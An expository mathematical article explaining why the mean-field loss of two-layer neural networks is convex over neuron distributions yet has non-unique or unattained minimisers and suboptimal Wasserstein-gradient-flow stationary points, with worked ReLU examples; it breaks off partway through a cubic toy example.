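# Why convexity in the mean-field limit does not guarantee a unique global optimum for neural network training

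## From many neurons to a distribution of neurons

The mean-field limit describes a neural network at infinite width. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. As a function of the weights, the loss usually has many valleys, and a method that only moves downhill may end in a poor one. In the mean-field limit, the loss is instead a function of a probability distribution, which records what share of the network's neurons (its elementary units) has which weights. As a function of this distribution, the loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl and has no poor valleys.

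Optimisation theory handles convex problems well, but convexity in the mean-field limit explains at most part of why simple training methods succeed on very large networks. A convex function may have many minimisers, and training does not move through the space of distributions in the way that convex optimisation theory assumes. How far that theory's guarantees still hold depends on the starting weights, the type of neuron, the noise in training and the data.

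### The network and its loss

A two-layer network has one hidden layer of neurons. The "two layers" are its two sets of weights, one leading into the hidden neurons and one leading out. Each of the m hidden neurons receives the input x and produces a contribution φ(θ_i; x), where θ_i is the list of that neuron's own parameters. The output is the average of the contributions:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_i φ(θ_i; x)

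A typical neuron computes φ(θ; x) = a·σ(w·x + b), with parameters θ = (a, w, b). It takes a weighted sum of the input, adds an offset b, applies a fixed non-linear activation function σ, and multiplies the result by an output weight a. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0). The factor 1/m is the mean-field scaling. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, base everything that follows on the fact that the output is an average of m functions that share no parameters. This would no longer be true with a second hidden layer.

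Training the network requires a loss and examples, which are pairs of an input x and a label y. The standard choice of loss here is the squared loss, R(f) = 𝔼[½(f(x) − y)²], where 𝔼 is the average over either a finite training set or the whole population that the examples come from. As a function of the weights, the loss is F_m(θ_1, …, θ_m) = R(f). Most of the theory also covers other losses that are convex in the output f, such as the logistic loss for classification.

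Gradient descent lowers F_m in small steps, each of which shifts every neuron's parameters a little against the slope of the loss. Since each neuron contributes only 1/m of the output, its slope also carries a factor 1/m, and the usual convention multiplies the step by m to compensate. When the step size goes to zero, the sequence of steps becomes a smooth motion, the gradient flow:

dθ_i/dt = −m ∇_{θ_i} F_m

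The extra factor m keeps a neuron's speed from shrinking as the network gets wider, so the neuron still moves a noticeable distance during training when m is very large.

The loss F_m is not convex in the weights. If it were, the loss halfway between any two settings of the weights would be at most the average of the losses at those settings. Two neurons are enough to show that this fails. Let the input be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the label always be 1, and let each neuron contribute a·max(wx, 0). A neuron with positive w responds only to x = +1 and a neuron with negative w only to x = −1, so the network needs one of each. Setting (a, w) to (2, 1) for the first neuron and (2, −1) for the second gives an output of 1 on both inputs and a loss of 0. Swapping the two neurons gives the same output and loss. Halfway between these two settings, both neurons have (a, w) = (2, 0), so the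 output is 0 on both inputs and the loss is ½.

E, Ma and colleagues (2020) give the general form of this argument in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*. The minimisers of a convex function always form a convex set, so the loss cannot be convex if two weight settings reach its lowest value and some point on the line between them does not. They also cite a theorem on networks with smooth activation and more weights than data points, where the settings that fit the data perfectly generally form a smooth surface. Wherever that surface bends, the loss curves downwards in some direction at points arbitrarily close by. The loss is therefore non-convex right next to the best solutions, and not only in remote regions that training might avoid.

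### The loss as a function of a distribution

Swapping two neurons changes the list of weights and leaves the output as it was. The output, and with it the loss, depends only on which parameter values occur among the neurons and how often. That is exactly the information in the empirical distribution of the neurons,

μ = (1/m) Σ_i δ_{θ_i}

where δ_θ is a unit of mass at the single point θ. The two perfect settings in the example have the same μ, with half of its mass at (2, 1) and half at (2, −1). In terms of μ the output is f_μ(x) = ∫ φ(θ; x) dμ(θ), and the loss becomes the lifted risk,

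F(μ) = R(f_μ)

For a network of m neurons, F(μ) equals F_m exactly. The infinite-width limit allows μ to be any probability distribution over parameter values, including smooth ones that no finite list of neurons can reproduce. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (Peyré, 2025) describes the lifted risk as a continuous relaxation of the ordinary loss, meaning the same quantity on a larger domain.

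For the squared loss the lifted risk has a simple explicit form, which Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, use throughout their analysis. Multiplying out the square gives a constant, a term linear in μ and a term quadratic in μ:

F(μ) = C + ∫ V(θ) dμ(θ) + ½ ∬ U(θ, θ′) dμ(θ) dμ(θ′)

C = ½𝔼[y²], V(θ) = −𝔼[y φ(θ; x)], U(θ, θ′) = 𝔼[φ(θ; x) φ(θ′; x)]

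(Mei and colleagues leave out the ½ in the squared loss, so their expression is twice this one.) The constant C is the loss of a network that always outputs 0. V(θ) is low when the contribution of a neuron with parameters θ agrees with the labels. U(θ, θ′) is large when two neurons make similar contributions on the data, so it penalizes redundancy. The formula has the same form as the energy of a gas of particles, with V as an external field and U as an interaction between pairs, and much of the mathematics in this area comes from the study of such gases.

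In the two-neuron example, V(a, w) = −½a|w|. U is ½aa′|w||w′| when w and w′ have the same sign and 0 otherwise, because neurons whose weights have opposite signs respond to different inputs. For the perfect distribution, C is ½, the V term is −1 and the U term, including its factor of ½, is +½, so the three add up to 0.

The lifted risk is convex along mixtures. A mixture of two distributions μ₀ and μ₁ is the weighted average (1−s)μ₀ + sμ₁, with s between 0 and 1. The proof takes two lines:

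1. The output is an integral against μ, so it is linear in μ, and the mixture has output (1−s)f_{μ₀} + s f_{μ₁}.
2. The loss R is convex in the output, so F((1−s)μ₀ + sμ₁) ≤ (1−s)F(μ₀) + sF(μ₁).

The argument holds for any neuron function φ, however irregular. All of the non-linearity is inside φ, which is fixed at each parameter value, and only the share of neurons at each value varies. The inequality expresses a property called mixture convexity. For the squared loss, its right side exceeds its left by exactly ½s(1−s)𝔼[(f_{μ₀} − f_{μ₁})²]. The loss therefore curves only in directions that change the output, and it is flat between any two distributions that give the same function.

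Mixing distributions is different from averaging weights. In the example, if all neurons are at (2, 1), the network outputs 2 on one input and 0 on the other, and its loss is ½. Putting them all at (2, −1) swaps the outputs and gives the same loss. A mixture of these two distributions keeps neurons at both positions and changes only the share at each. With a share s at (2, −1), the outputs are 2(1−s) and 2s, and the loss is ½(1−2s)², a parabola that reaches 0 at s = ½. Averaging the weights of the two groups instead moves every neuron to (2, 0), where the loss is still ½.

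### The first variation and the test for a global minimum

For an ordinary function of several variables, the derivative gives the effect of a small change in each variable. The counterpart for the lifted risk is the first variation F′(μ)(u), the rate at which F changes when a little mass appears at the parameter value u. Formally, it is the function that satisfies, for every distribution ν and small s,

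F((1−s)μ + sν) = F(μ) + s ∫ F′(μ)(u) d(ν − μ)(u) + o(s)

where o(s) stands for terms that become negligible next to s. Adding a constant to F′(μ) makes no difference here, because μ and ν both have total mass 1. For the squared loss,

F′(μ)(u) = V(u) + ∫ U(u, θ) dμ(θ) = 𝔼[(f_μ(x) − y) φ(u; x)]

In the last expression, f_μ(x) − y is the network's current error on the input x, and F′(μ)(u) measures how closely the contribution of a neuron at u aligns with that error. Where F′(μ)(u) is strongly negative, a neuron at u would push the output in the direction that corrects the error, so having more neurons there would reduce it.

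The first variation also determines how neurons move during training. By the chain rule, the velocity −m∇_{θ_i}F_m of neuron i is −∇F′(μ)(θ_i), the negative gradient of the first variation at the neuron's position. All neurons descend the same surface, which changes as they move because it depends on μ. The limit takes its name from physics, where, as E and colleagues explain, a mean field is an average influence to which every particle contributes about equally, and particles interact only through it. In a two-layer network, the function f_μ plays that role.

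A distribution μ is a global minimiser of the lifted risk if and only if the first variation F′(μ) takes its lowest value over all parameter values at every point in the support of μ. The support is the set of parameter values around which μ has some mass, so for a finite network it is the set of its neurons. Mei and colleagues prove this result for the squared loss under mild continuity conditions.

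Suppose first that the condition holds, and let c be the lowest value of F′(μ). Because F is convex, it lies on or above its tangent at μ, so F(ν) ≥ F(μ) + ∫ F′(μ) d(ν − μ) for every ν. The integral of F′(μ) against μ is c, because μ has mass only where F′(μ) equals c. The integral against any other ν is at least c, because F′(μ) is never below c. Hence F(ν) ≥ F(μ), and μ is a global minimiser.

Suppose the condition fails. Then μ has some mass near a point θ₀ where F′(μ) is higher by Δ > 0 than at another point u₁. Moving a small share t of the total mass from near θ₀ to u₁ changes the lifted risk by about −Δt plus a term of order t². This change is negative for small enough t, so μ is not a minimiser.

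In the example, when half the neurons are at (2, 1) and half at (2, −1), the errors are 0, so F′(μ) is 0 at every u and the condition holds. When all neurons are at (2, 0), the output is 0 and F′(μ)(a, w) = −½a|w|. This is 0 at (2, 0) but −1 at (2, 1), so the condition fails, and moving mass to (2, 1) would lower the loss.

*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018), the source of the notation F_m, F and F′, states the test for a problem in which the total mass need not equal 1. One can then add or remove mass without compensating elsewhere, so the test requires F′(μ) to be nonnegative everywhere and 0 on the support. For probability distributions, the constant c need not be 0.

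Both versions compare the places where the network has neurons with all the places where it has none. The argument for a failed test also relies on moving mass directly from θ₀ to u₁, however far apart they are. Gradient descent never computes F′(μ) at the empty places and never makes such a jump.

### The best finite network and the best distribution

A real network has finitely many neurons, so the lifted risk would be of little use if its lowest value were far below what a finite network can reach. It is not. For the squared loss with the factor ½, the result of Mei and colleagues reads

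inf F ≤ inf F_m ≤ inf F + K/(2m)

where "inf" denotes the lowest attainable value and K is a bound on ∫ U(θ, θ) dν(θ), the average squared contribution of a neuron under a best distribution ν.

The left inequality is immediate, because every setting of m neurons is itself a distribution. For the right one, draw m neurons independently at random from ν. Their average output fluctuates around f_ν, as the average of any random sample does, and the expected loss exceeds F(ν) by

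(1/2m) [∫ U(θ, θ) dν(θ) − ∬ U(θ, θ′) dν(θ) dν(θ′)]

The second integral is 𝔼[f_ν(x)²], which cannot be negative, so the average excess over random draws is at most K/(2m). At least one draw does no worse than the average, and that draw is a setting of the weights with the required loss.

In the example K is 2, and the bound allows a gap of 1 for one neuron and ½ for two. The true gaps are smaller. The best single neuron has loss ¼, because it can fit only one of the two inputs, and two neurons reach 0. Bounds from this method are typically this loose. E and colleagues remark that random sampling gives the error of a typical draw rather than the best one, and they list a sharper estimate among the open problems. Still, the rate 1/m does not get worse as the input dimension grows, except through K, which makes it far better than the rates of classical approximation on a grid.

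The bound applies to the lowest loss a network can achieve, not to the loss that training finds. A network with a million neurons may have settings whose loss is within a few millionths of the optimum, but gradient descent from a given start may still end at a loss far above that. E and colleagues make the same distinction: approximation theory shows that good solutions exist, and they call it amazing that simple gradient descent can often find them. The bound does imply that if a very wide network ends training with a high loss, a lack of neurons is not the cause.

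### Origins of the convex view

The observation that neural network training is convex in the right variables predates the mean-field limit. Mei and colleagues trace it to two earlier works. In one of them, *Efficient agnostic learning of neural networks with bounded fan-in* (1996), Lee, Bartlett and Williamson proved that two-layer networks with a limited number of connections into each neuron are efficiently learnable in a probabilistic model of learning.

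The other, from the mid-2000s, is closer to the present subject. In *Convex Neural Networks*, Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues started from a conjecture, based on experience, that a network with many hidden neurons reaches about the same error whatever its random starting weights. They neither proved nor refuted it, but they did find a convex problem. If a network contains every possible hidden neuron, only the output weights remain to be learned, and the loss is convex in those weights. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values makes most of them zero, which leaves an ordinary finite network. For one common classification loss, they showed that n training examples never require more than n + 1 neurons.

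Their algorithm inserts one neuron at a time, each time choosing the neuron that best corrects the current errors, and stops when no possible neuron would improve the result. This stopping rule is equivalent to the test for a global minimum, so the algorithm has found the global optimum when it stops. However, finding the next neuron is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently once the inputs have many dimensions. The same work also describes ordinary training in terms of the convex problem. Changing an existing neuron's input weights moves its output weight from one variable to another, so the variable for the old position drops to zero and the variable for the new position takes on that weight.

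The older work left open how gradient descent, the method people actually use, behaves. Four groups studied this question in 2018. Mei and colleagues, who posted their paper first, analysed stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from one or a few examples per step. They showed that in a wide network the distribution of neurons follows a partial differential equation that does not depend on m. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, drew on the physics of interacting particles and derived the same equation by asymptotic arguments that are not fully rigorous. They also predicted how finite networks fluctuate around the limit. Chizat and Bach treated a wider family of problems, including the recovery of sharp spikes from a blurred signal, and gave conditions under which the infinite-width flow, if it converges, ends at a global minimum.

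The fourth group, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), proved a law of large numbers in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*. Although the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, the distribution of the trained weights approaches a single non-random limit as the width grows. They also trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, using 60,000 images, and plotted histograms of the trained weights for 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden neurons. The last three histograms are nearly identical. This is decent evidence that the distribution of neurons is stable at widths a computer can handle, though it does not show that this distribution is the best one.

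Research on convex reformulations has also continued. In *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, for example, Zeger and Pilanci (2026) study ReLU networks using the theory of sparse signals.

A network can also be made infinitely wide without the factor 1/m. With the usual starting weights, a sufficiently wide network then enters the neural tangent kernel regime, in which neurons hardly move and the network behaves like a linear model with frozen hidden weights. E and colleagues report that gradient descent in this regime provably reaches the lowest training loss at an exponential rate, but that the trained network predicts new data no better than the frozen model would. In the mean-field scaling, the hidden weights change substantially, so the easy proof of convergence no longer applies.

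Mei and colleagues note that the lifted risk is convex, then ask whether the landscape therefore becomes simple for large m, so that descent converges to a unique, or nearly unique, global optimum. Their answer is "generally negative". Gradient descent can change the distribution only by moving neurons continuously from where they are. Steepest descent under that restriction, called the Wasserstein gradient flow, can stop at distributions that do not satisfy the condition for a global minimum.

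## Why the best distribution need not be unique

Convexity does not guarantee that any distribution attains the lowest risk, that only one does, or that all those that do compute the same function. For ReLU networks with squared loss, a best distribution exists for some targets but not for others. When one exists, there are many, and they all give the same outputs on the data.

### Convex but not strictly convex

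A convex function can have a flat bottom. Only strict convexity, where the value midway between two different points always lies below the average of their values, rules out a second minimiser. Because the output is linear in μ, the squared loss is quadratic in s along a mixture μ_s = (1−s)μ₀ + sμ₁, with second derivative

d²F(μ_s)/ds² = 𝔼[(f_{μ₁}(x) − f_{μ₀}(x))²]

The lifted risk is convex but not strictly convex, because it is constant along the line segment between any two distributions that give the same outputs on the data. On a finite training set, such pairs always exist. With n examples, the output on the data is a list of n numbers, and for any n + 2 distinct parameter values there are two different distributions over those values that produce the same list.

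The same formula shows that all minimisers of F give the same outputs on the data. If μ₀ and μ₁ are both minimisers, convexity keeps the risk at its minimum along the whole mixture. The second derivative is then zero, so μ₀ and μ₁ agree on the data, though their functions may differ elsewhere. The minimisers therefore form a convex set. They also have the same first variation, since F′(μ) depends on μ only through the errors f_μ(x) − y.

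Without a strictly convex loss, even the optimal output may not be unique. Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*, gives the example of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear for larger ones. If the label at some input is −2 or 2 with equal probability, every output between −1 and 1 is optimal under this loss.

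### Many weight settings, one distribution

Swapping neurons produces many minima in weight space but no new distributions. Take the earlier example with inputs +1 and −1, label 1 and neurons a·max(wx, 0), and suppose that a is fixed at 2 and w can only be 1 or −1. The loss is 0 only when exactly half of the neurons have w = 1, so only one distribution minimises it. A network of 1,000 neurons can represent that distribution with about 10²⁹⁹ weight settings, one for each choice of the 500 neurons with w = 1. Having many equally good weight settings is therefore not evidence against a unique best distribution.

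### Many distributions, one function

With a and w free again, uniqueness fails for other reasons. One is that multiplying w by a positive factor and dividing a by the same factor leaves a ReLU neuron's contribution unchanged. For example, (a, w) = (2, 1), (1, 2) and (4, ½) all contribute 2·max(x, 0), so the half of the mass at (2, 1) can be spread in any way along the curve aw = 2 with w > 0 without changing the output.

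Splitting the mass at one point between several others can also leave the output unchanged. A neuron's contribution is proportional to a, so a quarter of the mass at (1, 1) and a quarter at (3, 1) produce the same output as half at (2, 1). So do a quarter at (4, 1) and a quarter at (0, 1), where neurons contribute nothing. Bach and Chizat generalize this by writing each neuron as a length r times a direction η. Scaling all of a ReLU neuron's parameters by c > 0 multiplies its contribution by c², so the network's output is the average of r²φ(η; x). This average depends only on the total r² in each direction, weighted by mass, so a few long neurons can replace many short ones.

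Finally, ReLU functions satisfy linear identities. On the interval [−1, 1],

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(1)

The first expression is a network with half its mass at (a, w, b) = (2, 1, 0) and half at (−2, −1, 0). The second has half its mass at (2, 1, 1) and half at (−2, 0, 1). If all inputs lie in the interval and the label is x, both networks have zero risk, and so does every mixture of them. Outside the interval, the two networks can differ. At x = −3, the first outputs −3 and the second outputs −1.

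Other identities hold for every input, the simplest being a pair of neurons (a, w, b) and (−a, w, b) in equal shares, whose outputs cancel. Wojtowytsch uses such cancelling distributions to build new minimisers from any given one. The construction shrinks the share of the given distribution from 1 to s, multiplies its weights by 1/√s to keep the output the same, and fills the remaining share 1−s with neurons that cancel. Wojtowytsch concludes that a minimiser "must be highly non-unique", and calls this a major obstacle for convergence proofs that linearise the problem.

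### When no best distribution exists

Sometimes distributions can approach the lowest risk but none can reach it. Wide networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, and through continuous functions they can approximate many discontinuous ones. But Wojtowytsch shows that if a distribution μ has a finite average squared weight, its output f_μ is Lipschitz, changing by at most ∫|θ|² dμ per unit of input, so it cannot have a jump.

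Suppose the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] and the label is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. The function n·ReLU(x + 1/n) − n·ReLU(x) is 0 up to x = −1/n, then rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Its loss is 1/(12n), so the infimum of the loss is 0, but no distribution attains it. Two neurons can represent this function for each n, but their weights a and w must have size about √(2n), which grows without limit. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, describe this collapse of two neurons as the common mechanism behind earlier examples of fixed-size networks converging to a function that no network of that size can represent.

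*On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation* (Dereich and Kassing, 2023) proves that an optimal ReLU network exists at every finite width if the target is continuous, the loss is strictly convex, and the inputs have a continuous density that is positive on a bounded convex region. The proof first adds the discontinuous limit functions to the set of networks, which guarantees a minimiser, and then shows that some ordinary network does better than any of the added functions. This argument fails for a smooth activation σ, because the corresponding limit is its derivative σ′, which is also smooth. *On the existence of minimizers in shallow residual ReLU neural network optimization* (Dereich, Jentzen and Kassing, 2023) lists five common smooth activations, including the hyperbolic tangent and the logistic function, for which minimisers need not exist even when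 the target is a polynomial. It also gives a ReLU counterexample in which the region of inputs is not convex.

A best network can exist at every finite width even when no best distribution exists at infinite width. For example, the target √|x| is continuous, so each finite width has a best network under the conditions of Dereich and Kassing. But the target is infinitely steep at 0, so no distribution with finite average squared weight represents it, and the lifted risk has no minimiser.

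Classification is a more common case. The logistic loss log(1 + e^{−y f(x)}), with labels y = ±1, falls towards 0 as y f(x) grows but never reaches it. In the two-input example, an output of 1 on both inputs gives a loss of 0.31, an output of 5 gives 0.007 and an output of 10 gives 0.00005. If a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its output weights lowers the loss further, so there is no finite optimum. Label noise removes this problem. If the label at x is 1 with probability 0.9, the best output is log 9, about 2.2. Without noise the weights grow for ever, but Wojtowytsch notes that the classifier still settles, citing *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) for the result that training tends to the classifier with the largest margin.

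### What a norm penalty changes

The usual remedy is weight decay, which adds a penalty (λ/2)∫|θ|² dμ on the average squared weight and keeps the weights from growing without bound. In the two-input example with logistic loss, an output of c on both inputs incurs a penalty of at least 2λc, so the best c is now finite. It is 3.9 for λ = 0.01 and 6.2 for λ = 0.001.

The penalty is linear in μ, however, so it adds nothing to the second derivative along a mixture. The penalised risk is still convex and still not strictly convex. (Entropy regularisation is not linear in μ, and Mei and colleagues prove that adding it as well does give a unique minimising distribution.)

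Some of the redundancies still disappear, because their penalties now differ. For a given product aw, the penalty ½(a² + w²) is smallest when |a| = |w|. Among neurons that contribute 2·max(x, 0), the one at (a, w) = (√2, √2) has a weighted penalty of 2λ, compared with 2.5λ at (2, 1) and about 8.1λ at (4, ½). Cancelling pairs add to the penalty without changing the network's output, so an optimal network has none. Once each neuron is balanced, the two networks for x on [−1, 1] have penalties of 2λ and about 2.4λ. This ranking depends on penalizing the offset b. If b is not penalized, the constant term adds almost nothing, and the second network has the lower penalty, about λ.

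Even with weight decay, a ReLU network can have fewer but larger active neurons without changing its output or penalty. For example, a share p of neurons at θ can be replaced by a share p/4 at 2θ, with the rest at 0. A network with a non-zero output therefore has many optimal distributions. The penalty might still determine a unique function, including its values between the data points.

### The solution set of penalised ReLU networks

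For a finite training set this can be worked out exactly. Pilanci and Ergen's *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020) turned the penalised problem into a convex one without going to infinite width. Each ReLU neuron is active on some training inputs and silent on the others, and only finitely many such patterns are possible. Among neurons with the same pattern, the contribution on the training data is linear in the product of output and input weights. For each pattern i, let u_i collect these products for neurons with positive output weights, and v_i for those with negative ones. The problem becomes

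minimise L(Σ_i D_i X(u_i − v_i)) + λ Σ_i (‖u_i‖ + ‖v_i‖)

Here L is the loss, X is the matrix of training inputs, and D_i sets to zero the rows where pattern i is inactive. Each u_i and v_i must be a weight vector that produces pattern i. The norms are not squared because, among neurons with the same product, the balanced one has the smallest penalty, which is λ times the size of that product. The convex problem has the same minimum as network training once the width reaches a threshold no larger than the number of examples. Ergen and Pilanci's *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that solvers find the global optimum in polynomial time when the rank of the data matrix is fixed.

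*Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) uses this form to describe all the solutions. If the loss is strictly convex, every solution has the same outputs on the training data. Each u_i and v_i also points in the same direction in every solution where it is nonzero, because averaging two solutions with different directions would shorten the vectors and lower the penalty. Only the lengths can differ. The solutions are all the choices of non-negative lengths that produce the required outputs. They form a polytope, a region with flat faces, which may be a single point or contain infinitely many points.

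Their smallest example has two training points, (−√3, 1) and (√3, 1), and a penalty of strength 0.1 that includes offsets. (Their networks sum the neurons instead of averaging them, which for ReLU only rescales the weights.) Three directions are available and only two outputs have to match, so one degree of freedom is left. The optimal functions are

f_t(x) = 0.475t·[ReLU(√3x + 1) + ReLU(−√3x + 1)] + 0.95(1 − 2t), for t between 0 and ½

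Every distribution in this family outputs 0.95 at both training points and has the same penalised objective, 0.0975. At t = 0 the function is 0.95 everywhere. At t = ½ it is 0.475 at x = 0 and about 4.35 at x = 10. The penalised problem therefore has unique optimal predictions at the training points but a continuum of them everywhere else.

Width determines how much of this continuum a network can represent. One neuron can produce only the constant function. Two neurons can produce only the functions at t = 0 and t = ½, so a two-neuron network has two separate optimal functions. Three neurons can produce the whole family, and one solution deforms continuously into the other. Kim and colleagues prove that the set of optimal weights is connected once the network has more neurons than training examples. Minima that look unrelated in a narrow network can therefore belong to one convex set of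 distributions, most of which have more distinct neurons than that network can hold.

How often the optimal function is non-unique depends on details of the penalty. A minimum-norm interpolator is a network that fits the data exactly with the smallest possible weights. For one-dimensional inputs, when the penalty includes the offsets, Kim and colleagues construct infinitely many datasets that each have infinitely many such interpolators. Adding an unpenalized linear term to the output restores uniqueness for one-dimensional inputs, but not for two-dimensional ones. They conjecture that datasets with more than one minimum-norm interpolator have measure zero.

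When the penalty leaves out offsets, the best distribution is usually not unique. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis et al., 2026) studies labels of ±1 on a line and looks for the smallest weights with y f(x) ≥ 1 at every point, assuming at least three changes of label, suitably placed around 0. If offsets are not penalized, a bend in the function adds only its change of slope to the penalty. Within a run of equal labels, one sharp bend and several gentle ones then add the same amount, and there are in general infinitely many optimal functions. If offsets are penalized, a bend at position p adds √(1 + p²) times its change of slope. Merging two bends then strictly lowers the penalty, which leaves one bend in each run between two label changes and a single optimal function.

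Martinet and Bungert show that as weight decay tends to zero, subsequences of the penalised solutions converge to minimum-norm solutions, the minimisers of the original problem with the smallest weights. With free offsets and logistic loss, Drabik and colleagues find that the limit must satisfy a further condition. After rescaling to a fixed margin, all the bends within a run of equal labels must lie between two neighbouring training inputs, which excludes most minimum-norm functions.

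## Why gradient descent does not use the convexity

Mixture convexity does little to show whether training reaches an optimal distribution. It describes how the loss changes when some neurons are removed from one place in parameter space and the same number are added in another. Gradient descent instead moves neurons continuously through that space, and along such paths the loss can have barriers and suboptimal stationary points.

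### From moving neurons to a moving distribution

In the gradient flow, the neuron at θ_i has velocity −∇F′(μ)(θ_i). To see how μ itself changes, take any smooth function g of the parameters and follow its average over the neurons. The chain rule gives

d/dt ∫ g dμ_t = (1/m) Σ_i ∇g(θ_i)·(dθ_i/dt) = −∫ ∇g·∇F′(μ_t) dμ_t

The individual neurons have dropped out, and only their distribution remains. Integration by parts moves the derivative off g. Since g was arbitrary, the result is an equation for μ_t alone:

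∂μ_t/∂t = div(μ_t ∇F′(μ_t))

This is the continuity equation, which also governs the density of a moving fluid. The flux, −μ_t∇F′(μ_t), is the amount of mass that passes each point per unit of time. Its divergence, div, is what leaves a small region minus what enters it. The mass in a region therefore changes only by what crosses its boundary.

The equation does not contain the width m, so it also makes sense for a smooth density of neurons. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) proves that, if the neuron function is smooth and grows at most quadratically, the equation has exactly one solution for each starting distribution with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The paper also shows that solutions with nearby starting distributions stay close over any fixed period.

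Mei and colleagues describe the main consequence as local mass conservation. Suppose that for some stretch of training all the neurons lie in two separate bounded regions of parameter space. The share of neurons in each region then stays constant during that stretch, because no neuron can get from one region to the other without crossing the gap. Along a mixture path, however, the share in one region can fall while the share in the other rises, even though the gap stays empty.

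### Steepest descent in the Wasserstein distance

The flow still descends as steeply as possible, given a particular way of measuring how far apart two distributions are. The Wasserstein distance W₂ is the least root-mean-square distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into another:

W₂(μ, ν)² = min_γ ∫ |θ − θ′|² dγ(θ, θ′)

Here γ is a transport plan, which specifies how much mass goes from each θ to each θ′, and the minimum is over all plans that start with μ and end with ν. For two networks of m neurons each, the best plan matches the neurons one to one, and W₂² is the average squared distance between matched neurons. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons have distance 0 between them.

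Steepest descent needs a distance because "steepest" means the largest drop in loss for a given length of step. Bach and Chizat define the flow through short time steps h. Each step moves from μ_t to the distribution ν that minimises

F(ν) + W₂(μ_t, ν)²/(2h)

For a network with m neurons and a small h, the second term is (1/2hm) Σ_i |θ′_i − θ_i|², where θ′_i is the new position of neuron i. Setting the derivative of the whole objective with respect to θ′_i to zero gives θ′_i − θ_i = −hm∇_{θ_i}F_m, which is a gradient descent step with the factor m that keeps neurons moving in wide networks. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent on the weights is therefore steepest descent of the lifted risk in W₂, which is called the Wasserstein gradient flow.

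The same formula explains why the flow never jumps, even when a jump would lower the loss. Suppose the first variation F′(μ) is lower by Δ at a point u₁ than at θ₀, where some neurons are, and the two points are a distance D apart. Moving a share t of the mass from θ₀ to u₁ lowers the loss by about Δt and adds tD²/(2h) to the distance term. Both amounts are proportional to t, so moving a smaller share does not help. The jump lowers the sum of the loss and the distance term only if h exceeds D²/(2Δ), which is false once h is small enough. But shifting neurons a small distance d down a slope of steepness k lowers the loss by about kd per unit of mass and adds only d²/(2h), so it lowers the sum for small enough d, however small h is. The flow therefore depends on the slope of F′(μ) where the neurons are, not on differences in its value between distant points.

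### Stationary points and minimisers

The loss falls along the flow at the rate

dF(μ_t)/dt = −∫ |∇F′(μ_t)(θ)|² dμ_t(θ)

This is the mean squared speed of the neurons. The loss therefore never rises, and the flow stops exactly when no neuron has a slope to descend. The condition for a stationary point, which Mei and colleagues prove for the squared loss, stands beside the test for a global minimum as follows:

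- Stationary point: ∇F′(μ)(θ) = 0 at every θ in the support of μ.
- Global minimum: F′(μ)(θ) is the lowest value of F′(μ) at every θ in the support of μ.

If the first variation F′(μ) is smooth, every global minimiser is a stationary point, because its neurons all sit at the lowest points of F′(μ), where the slope is zero. A stationary point may not be a global minimiser, because the slope is also zero at local minima, saddles and maxima, and F′(μ) can take different values at different neurons. Stationarity also puts no restriction on F′(μ) where there are no neurons.

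The simplest case is a network whose weights are all zero. In the earlier example with inputs +1 and −1, label 1 and neurons a·max(wx, 0), this network outputs 0 and has loss ½. Its first variation is −½a|w|, which has zero slope at (0, 0), so the neurons never move under gradient flow. The first variation is −½ at (1, 1), so moving neurons there would lower the loss.

The two conditions coincide if μ has mass everywhere, because the slope of F′(μ) is then zero everywhere, so F′(μ) is constant and every point is a minimum. But a flow can start with neurons spread over the whole space and still concentrate them on a few points in the limit. Conditions that exclude bad limits, such as those of Chizat and Bach, have to account for this.

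Convexity does not close the gap between the two conditions. For any competitor ν, it gives

F(μ) − F(ν) ≤ ∫ F′(μ) dμ − ∫ F′(μ) dν

The excess loss of μ over ν is at most the average of F′(μ) under μ minus its average under ν. In ordinary convex optimisation, the corresponding bound is the size of the gradient times the distance to the optimum, so when that distance is bounded, a small gradient guarantees a small excess loss. In the Wasserstein flow, the speed depends on the slope of F′(μ) at the neurons, but the bound depends on its values, including at places no neuron has visited. The slope can therefore be zero at every neuron while the difference between the averages is large.

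The neuron-inserting algorithm of Bengio and colleagues does use mixture convexity, at the price of an NP-hard search at every step.

### The cubic example

A problem with a single parameter per neuron makes the difference explicit. It has no input, and the network's output has to equal 3:

φ(θ) = θ³ − 3θ,  f = ∫ φ dμ,  F(μ) = ½(f − 3)²

As θ increases, φ rises to 2 at θ = −1, falls to −2 at θ = 1 and then rises without limit, reaching 3 at about θ = 2.104. The lifted risk is convex along mixtures, like every loss of this type, and its lowest value is 0. The first variation is F′(μ)(u) = (f − 3)φ(u), so each neuron moves according to

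dθ/dt = 3(3 − f)(θ² − 1)

Suppose all the neurons are at θ = −1. The output is 2, the loss is 0.5 and the velocity is zero, so this is a stationary point. It fails the test for a global minimum, because F′(μ) is lower at θ = 2.104 (−3) than at θ = −1 (−2).

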